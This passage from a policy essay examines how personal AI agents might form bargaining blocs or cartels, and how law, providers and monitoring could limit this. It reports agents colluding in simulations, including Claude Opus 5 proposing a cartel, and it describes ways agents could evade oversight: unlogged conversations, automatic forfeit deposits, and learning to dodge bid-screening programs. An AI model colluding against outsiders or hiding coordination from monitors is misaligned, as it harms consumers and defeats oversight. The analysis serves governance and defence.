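| California | January 2026 | Shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data, if they involve a conspiracy or coercion | Not if only consumers use it |
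| Connecticut | January 2026 | Setting rents with software that processes competitors' nonpublic data to advise landlords | No |
| New Jersey | From July 2027 | Setting or recommending rents with sensitive data from several landlords | Probably not |

California's law is the only one of the four that covers every industry. The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. The definition of "person" excludes end consumers, so an agent that only tenants or shoppers use shouldn't count as a common pricing algorithm. But the exclusion applies only to this section of the law, so California's older ban on conspiracies could still cover consumers who act together.

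Drivers may face more legal risk. They aren't end consumers of the rides they sell, and the law counts the pay of employees and contractors as a price. An agent that used other drivers' accepted fares to recommend a minimum fare could fit the definition. Using it would be illegal only as part of a conspiracy, or if somebody coerced drivers into following its recommendation. The law doesn't define coercion, so a deposit that drivers lose if they accept less than the minimum might qualify. But Californian antitrust law also says that labour isn't a commodity, which might protect drivers.

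The same law helps plaintiffs who have not yet seen any internal messages, because they only have to describe facts that make a conspiracy plausible and don't have to rule out that the companies acted independently. A related law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies from $1 million to $6 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk*.

The wording of New Jersey's law comes closest to covering tenants' agents. According to Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts Algorithmic Rent-Setting Law*, it forbids anyone to collect sensitive information from several rental owners and use it to recommend rents. Agents in one building would have data about only one landlord. A citywide network that compared leases and recommended what tenants should offer would have data about hundreds of landlords, but the data would come from tenants rather than owners. The rest of the law concerns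 coordination between landlords, so a court would probably not apply it to such a network.

All four laws could cover a personal agent that works for a landlord. New York's ban covers software that collects data from at least two unaffiliated owners or managers, processes it and recommends terms to one of them (Morgan Lewis, *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement*, 2025). Two people who each rent out a spare apartment might ask the same agent what to charge. If the agent used one owner's confidential rent to advise the other, the second owner could break the law by following the advice, provided she knew or recklessly ignored where the advice came from.

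## Ways to support, limit and monitor coordination between agents

Authorities can enforce competition law only against agreements that somebody discovers, and private channels between agents make those agreements harder to discover. The encryption that stops the landlord from reading the tenants' messages also stops investigators from reading the paving contractors' messages. A back door for investigators would weaken the tenants' protection too, because the landlord might bribe someone who has access to it. In the town that bans criticism of its mayor, the investigators work for the mayor and could use the back door to identify critics.

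However, the tenants and the contractors need secrecy for different lengths of time. The tenants need it while they organise, when the landlord could still single out the first few. Once 60 have joined, they want him to know they're bargaining together. The contractors' minimum bid works only while the town believes the bids are independent, so they have to hide their agreement for as long as it lasts. A rule that groups may form in private but must bargain openly would therefore do the tenants little harm. The contractors would break it, but they would have no innocent explanation if somebody found their messages.

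### Public money for agents

Krier's vouchers and publicly funded agents would help people who can't afford to take part. He also suggests that the law may need a "right to an agent". If 30 of the 100 tenants couldn't pay $20 a month, agents for them would cost $7,200 a year, while the rent increase would cost the building's tenants $180,000. At the same price, agents for ten million poor households would cost $2.4 billion a year. Krier expects such costs to fall towards zero as the technology becomes a commodity.

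His more targeted vouchers might not cover the tenants, since a rent negotiation falls between healthcare, which he would subsidise, and a dispute over garage parking, which he wouldn't. He concedes that a central list of essential services would bring back the planner he wants to avoid. A flat allowance that people can spend as they like doesn't need such a list.

A city that supplies its residents with agents has a conflict of interest whenever those residents bargain with it, for example as public housing tenants. Giving residents vouchers instead reduces the conflict, because they choose their own provider and the city doesn't have to know what they use the agent for. Neither approach helps prevent cartels, whose members can usually pay for their own agents.

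### A right to bring one's own agent

A shopping agent is of little use if shops can block it. In March 2026 a US federal district court barred Perplexity's agent from shopping on Amazon for its users. According to JOLT Digest, the case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers, and the court held that a user's consent doesn't replace the platform's authorisation.

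The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in August. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the court concluded that the user, with the help of Perplexity's tool, is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law. Candelon, Andres and Manchon report that the court refused Amazon a rehearing in September, but that the underlying case continues.

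The ruling makes it harder to treat a user's agent as a hacker, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to serve one. A right to use one's own agent would probably need legislation. Shops would have some fair objections, since agents can overload a website or buy up concert tickets in seconds. A law could let shops limit requests and demand proof that an agent acts for a real customer, but forbid them to exclude agents merely for ignoring advertisements.

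The agents also have to be able to reach each other. If three providers each served a third of the building and each let its agents talk only to each other, the largest possible bloc would have about 33 members, and the tenants need 60. Protocols such as A2A could connect agents from different providers, but each provider has to allow it. Lawmakers could require the largest providers to accept messages from other companies' agents, though this would also bring more spam and impostors. This requirement would probably help the tenants more than the contractors, because five contractors can phone each other.

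### Legal protection for registered blocs

An American landlord could in theory sue a single tenant for three times what a whole group of tenants had saved by bargaining together, and even a small risk of that may keep people from joining. A *safe harbour*, a rule that protects anyone who meets certain conditions, could remove that risk. For example, lawmakers could protect groups whose members rent or buy for their own use, if the group registers and tells the other side that it is bargaining collectively.

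The register could show what the bloc wants, who it is bargaining with and how many members it has, but not their names. An official, or a program in a secure enclave, would check that each member has a lease. This check would also help the tenants negotiate, because the landlord would have reason to believe that 60 of them had joined.

A register of people who organise is dangerous if it leaks, so registration should be voluntary and happen only after the group reaches its threshold. Contractors might abuse the scheme by registering as a group that buys asphalt together and then discussing their bids in its meetings. The protection should therefore cover only the registered purchase, not the prices at which members sell.

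The safe harbour could also require votes and a right to leave, which protect members from their own bloc. Suppose the landlord offers a rent of $1,575 without repairing the lift, and 40 of the 60 members want to accept. A member on the fifth floor who uses a wheelchair would be outvoted on the repair she cares about most. But if members could leave at any time, the landlord could buy them off one by one. A compromise would let members leave until the bloc sends its demand, then keep them in the bloc until an agreed date, and release anyone who votes against the final offer.

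When a group of users votes on an offer, the users should cast the votes themselves. If 60 agents run on the same model and vote on their users' behalf, the result mostly reflects that model's evaluation of the offer.

Courts generally won't help a cartel punish a member who leaves, which makes cartels less stable. Agents could get around this by putting the members' deposits into a program that pays out automatically. A contractor who bid below the agreed minimum would then lose his deposit without anyone going to court. Investigators should look for such deposits, since few honest competitors have a reason to agree to forfeit money to each other if they lower their prices.

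### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

The largest public effort described here to build coordination tools comes from ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out a programme to let agents find partners, negotiate and check that everyone keeps the agreement, without a platform in the middle that controls identities, rules and fees. The budget is nearly £50 million, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* lists "networks of personal agents" among the things the programme should make possible.

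ARIA is funding open-source tools, fundamental research and a testing ground called the Arena. Teams that build the tools or do the research can get £100,000 to £3 million each for projects of 3 to 18 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The research money will also pay for three research centres. For the Arena, ARIA offered a builder up to £10 million over at most three years, in a call that Innovate UK Business Connect carried in spring 2026.

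ARIA's Arena will be a physical space in Britain where agents run small businesses that trade with each other, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run the most successful organisation, while ARIA will reward others, called red teams, for finding weaknesses. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to do so in early 2027.

The agents get one score for completing their task and another for respecting their security policy, for example by not leaking data. In one challenge under consideration, agents would earn points for finding out what their private data have in common and lose points if anyone learned more than that. They wouldn't be told that private set intersection solves the problem. Another goal is a contract under which a recipient deletes data after an agreed time and proves it. This could help the tenant in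 apartment 12, whose agent currently can't check whether a neighbour's agent has deleted their conversation.

ARIA worries that agents with cryptographic skills may "collude and cartelise against humans". Its programme could make this easier, because it plans to publish most of its tools, and contractors could then use them as freely as tenants could. The programme also lists hiding messages from oversight as one of the new abilities that give agents an advantage over people.

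The two scores don't measure harm to outsiders. If several businesses in the Arena secretly fixed their prices, they could still complete their tasks and leak nothing, and so do well on both. ARIA could correct this fairly easily by measuring what customers pay and comparing it with the competitive price. Andon Labs, which is helping to build the Arena, is a suitable partner for this because agents running its simulated vending machines have already formed several cartels.

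### Rules built into the agent

Providers could also train or instruct their agents not to join cartels. A general ban on illegal acts doesn't help much if the agent doesn't recognise an illegal agreement or, like Claude Opus 5 in the vending machine simulation, proposes one anyway.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested how well a written ban works. Two simulated firms repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. They could avoid competing by each leaving one product to the other. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes with the same model on both sides and sometimes with different ones. The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions:

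| Condition | Average collusion, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | Markets with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule against collusion | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban in the prompt | No reliable improvement | No reliable improvement |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.8 | 5.6% |

In the third condition, an ordinary program monitored what the firms produced and opened a case when the pattern looked suspicious. Another program then issued a warning, imposed a fine or suspended the firm from the market for several rounds. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to as much as 100% for repeated violations. Firms could earn credits that reduced their penalties by returning to competition.

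The study probably overstates how well the penalties would work elsewhere. The program penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same two behaviours to measure collusion. The agents may partly have learned to score low on those measures. The study also tested a ban only in the prompt, so a ban that a provider trains into the model might work better.

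Whoever imposes such penalties must be able to see how every firm behaves and collect money from each one. An online marketplace can do both for the sellers on its site, but a model provider can't, because it sees only its own customers.

A provider's rule also has to allow legitimate groups to coordinate. A ban on agreeing on prices with other agents would stop the contractors, but also the tenants' bloc. A narrower rule could require an agent to refuse when its user wants to agree on prices, output or bids with users who sell competing products. This would allow the tenants' bloc, but it would not stop the households that hold down cleaners' pay, and it would need an exception for drivers who bargain over their own pay.

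The agent would also depend on what others tell it, and Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments suggest that the wording of an offer can determine whether an agent accepts it. A contractor could exploit this by describing his cartel as a working group. Conversely, a landlord could persuade a tenant's agent that her neighbours' group chat is unfair to him.

Prompers, Ford and Plötz, in *Agentic AI*, advise firms to build compliance with competition law into their agents from the start, monitor prompts and training data, and carry out audits. Firms have a reason to follow this advice if they want to avoid fines, but a firm that wants to form a cartel can run an open model on its own computers, where no provider can enforce its rules.

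### Markets that are hard to rig

A buyer such as the town can make cartels less stable without reading anyone's messages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects methods used against human cartels and discusses how they would work on agents.

One option is for the town to take sealed bids, which make it easier for a firm to cheat on a bidding ring. Agents could weaken this protection by proving to each other what they bid, for example by sending their bids from an enclave that reports them to the whole ring. The town could respond by letting each firm replace its bid through a separate channel until the deadline, so that proof of an earlier bid wouldn't show what the firm finally bid.

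The town should also consider what it publishes afterwards. If it names every bidder and price, the contractors can easily check who kept to the minimum. Hiding the losing bids makes this harder, but also helps a corrupt official favour a friend. Publishing them a year later might be a reasonable compromise. The European Commission used a similar remedy when it made container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they hadn't committed to.

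Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents pseudonyms that change over time, because a cartel needs to know which members have cheated. This could work on a marketplace with thousands of small sales, but hardly for road work, where everyone can see whose machines are on the road. If a messaging service changed every agent's pseudonym, it would break up the tenants' bloc along with the cartels. Changing pseudonyms should therefore be used in markets where sellers compete, but not in the channels people use to organise.

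Newcomers also disrupt cartels. Until 2012, France's three mobile networks avoided selling cheap plans that would have taken customers from their expensive ones. When a fourth network, Free Mobile, entered the market, all three launched cheap brands of their own. The town could similarly invite contractors from further away without burdening legitimate groups.

### Rewards for the first to report

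Many competition authorities waive penalties for the first cartel member that confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way in 2016, when the European Commission fined the other members of MAN's cartel €2.93 billion in total.

Suppose a paving contractor expects to earn another $200,000 from a five-member cartel and would pay a $1 million fine if anyone exposed it. Without immunity, he has no reason to confess, because he would pay the fine. With immunity for the first member to report, staying silent is worth the risk only if he thinks the chance of exposure is below 20%. Each member knows that the other four are making the same calculation, which makes exposure more likely.

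Agents could strengthen this effect, because an agent that has saved its signed messages can hand over convincing evidence in seconds. But Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may also file false reports about competitors, punish those who confess, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. Agents are easy to copy or replace, so the rewards and penalties should go to the companies behind them.

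A marketplace could break up a price-fixing cartel without relying on confessions. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee in which the platform promises to compensate the first agent that cuts its price for lost revenue, but only if the others then cut their prices to punish it. If the agents believe the promise, one of them breaks the cartel immediately and the platform never has to pay.

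Unlike most other limits, immunity for those who report collusion doesn't hinder lawful blocs, because their members have nothing to confess. It wouldn't do much against agents that have learned to charge high prices without any agreement, since their owners may not know there is anything to report.

### Caps on the size of a bloc

A cap on their share of demand could prevent groups of buyers from becoming too powerful. If the village households' bloc could make up no more than 15% of the demand for cleaners, even a complete boycott by its members would lower the price only from $50 to about $46. The other households would hire most of the cleaners the bloc turned away.

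The same cap would make a bloc nearly useless against the internet provider, where it could do the most good. A bloc with 15% of the provider's subscribers could threaten only $240 of the $1,600 a month the provider earns at the monopoly price. A sensible cap would therefore be higher when the other side has more market power. A competition authority can estimate market power in a national market, but hardly in every apartment building.

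People could also evade a cap by splitting into several blocs. Seven blocs with 14% of the households each would represent nearly the whole village, and their agents might make the same demand without communicating if they all ran on the same model. For small groups, such as the tenants of a single landlord, a simple exemption would take less effort than a cap.

### Agent identifiers

Investigators can't act on a suspicious bid if they don't know whose agent made it. An identifier could work like a car's number plate, which lets the police find the owner without identifying them to every passer-by. *Agentic AI can run amok*, a column in Mint, calls for records of who deployed which agents so that courts can assign liability.

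In August 2026, the Center for AI Safety and the Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield held a workshop where 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and other organisations also discussed agent IDs. The proposals in AI Frontiers that draw on this workshop also include "model deployment cards", reports on how agents behave once people are using them, and ways to stop rogue agents from acquiring large amounts of money.

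An identifier should belong to the person or company behind the agent. If it belonged to the model, a company could escape a penalty by changing the model slightly and registering it as new, a problem that Idowu and colleagues compare to the ship of Theseus. Identifiers tied to people would also make it harder for the landlord to invent 25 tenants.

Identifiers create a risk because somebody has to keep the list that connects the numbers to names. In the mayor's town, that list would show whose agent had joined the opposition. If only agents that sign contracts, make payments or submit bids needed an identifier, people could still talk without one. The tenants could then organise anonymously and identify themselves to the landlord when they sign.

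### Records that only a court can open

Identifiers show who took part in a conversation, but not what they agreed on. Idowu and colleagues propose that platforms log agents' messages, actions and use of memory from the start, as other high-stakes industries do. A complete log of a personal agent would record much of its user's private life.

The agents could encrypt the log and split the key among a court, the provider and an independent trustee, so that any two could open it together. This would stop a curious employee or a single corrupt judge, but not a government that controls the courts and can threaten the provider. A collection of millions of people's conversations would also attract thieves, even if encrypted.

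A less intrusive method is for users to keep the text and deposit only its hash. The hash reveals practically nothing about a long conversation, but if a court later orders a user to hand over the text, the court can use the hash to check that nobody has altered it. A user could still delete the text and accept the penalty. Agents could also agree on a minimum bid in a conversation that they never log.

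Lawmakers could limit the burden on legitimate groups by requiring such records only from agents that set prices or submit bids for a business. The tenants' conversations would then remain entirely private. A contractor might try to avoid the rule by colluding through his personal agent, but he would find it hard to explain why he used it to discuss his company's tenders.

### Screening prices and bids

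Authorities can also look for signs of cartels in tender results. Screening programs compare the bids in many tenders and flag unusual patterns, such as prices that are very close together or firms that take turns winning. According to Idowu and colleagues, programs trained on known cartels can distinguish rigged tenders from competitive ones fairly reliably, sometimes even in another country or when only some of the bidders collude.

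Even a good screen produces many false alarms, because most tenders are not rigged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and the screen flags 80% of these and 10% of the others. It then flags 40 rigged tenders and 95 that are not, so about seven in ten alarms are false. An alarm is a good reason to investigate, but not enough to punish anyone.

Screening puts very little burden on legitimate groups, since the authority uses data the buyer already has and doesn't read any messages. But agents can learn which patterns the program flags and change their bids to avoid detection. Some collusion also leaves no trace in any single agent's prices, so an authority has to compare many agents or use other methods to find it.

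Coordination is even harder to monitor when agents bargain in private. An article presented by PYMNTS contrasts sellers' algorithms, whose public prices authorities can audit, with agents that bargain privately for people, for example over the last seat on a plane. These agents may reach a cartel-like result through messages that nobody records and that people might not understand. If two travellers' agents agree that only one of them will ask for the seat, the airline may sell it for $200 instead of $350, and authorities would have no series of prices to screen.

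The argument is strongest for deals that happen only once. An airline that sells thousands of last seats could notice its average price had fallen, although it wouldn't know why. An authority could send its own agents into the market to wait for an invitation to collude. That would work against rings that accept strangers, as a ring of shoppers' agents might, but five contractors who have known each other for years wouldn't invite a sixth. Undercover agents would also make tenants more suspicious of each other, since a landlord could use the same trick.

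### The Cooperative AI Foundation and Brookings memo

In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a workshop in Paris on how to govern systems of many agents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises the resulting recommendations under five headings:

- *Identify:* create standard agent IDs and registries of models.
- *Evaluate:* test how agents behave with each other, including whether they collude.
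- *Monitor:* watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which the agents act.
- *Report:* collect reports of incidents before they grow into larger failures.
- *Incentivise:* use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward good behaviour.

Testing and incident reports would place almost no burden on a tenants' group, because developers and companies would do most of the work. Insurers could also help by charging a company more for a pricing agent that had formed cartels in tests. Continuous monitoring is much harder to reconcile with private organising. An automatic system that cut off any unusual burst of messages between strangers would be useful against a swarm of hacking agents, but it might also cut off 60 tenants organising two days after a rent increase.

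The workshop brought together 40 experts but didn't settle who should develop, carry out and oversee the measures. The question remained open at the Cooperative AI Foundation's follow-up seminar in September, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026).

### Provider, state or group

Krier compares the limits on agents to Russian dolls. The outermost doll is the law, which forbids crimes whatever the user wants. Each provider sets its own terms within the law, and the user decides within those terms. A user who finds a provider too strict can switch to another, and Krier expects this competition to make agents more loyal.

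This arrangement suits the tenants, who could switch providers if theirs didn't let its agents join a bloc, perhaps because landlords were among its best customers. But the contractors could switch too, and would choose whichever provider scrutinized them least. Competition between providers protects users from rules that are too strict, but it can't protect outsiders from rules that are too lax, because users choose the provider.

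Providers can act faster than any court and change millions of agents in a day, so they are well placed to block the clearest cases, such as rivals who agree on their bids. Letting providers judge every group's purpose would be risky, because they would have to read the group's messages and may earn money from the other side. The group knows best what its members want and should decide what to demand, how to vote and how members can leave, but it has little reason to care about the people its success harms.

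That leaves the state to protect outsiders, since only the state can compel evidence and fine companies that don't cooperate. It can do much of this by screening bids, rewarding confessions and requiring records from businesses, without access to tenants' or shoppers' conversations. If it does demand such access, a provider with users in many countries can't build it only for trustworthy courts, and would have to decide how to respond to an order from a judge who answers to the mayor.
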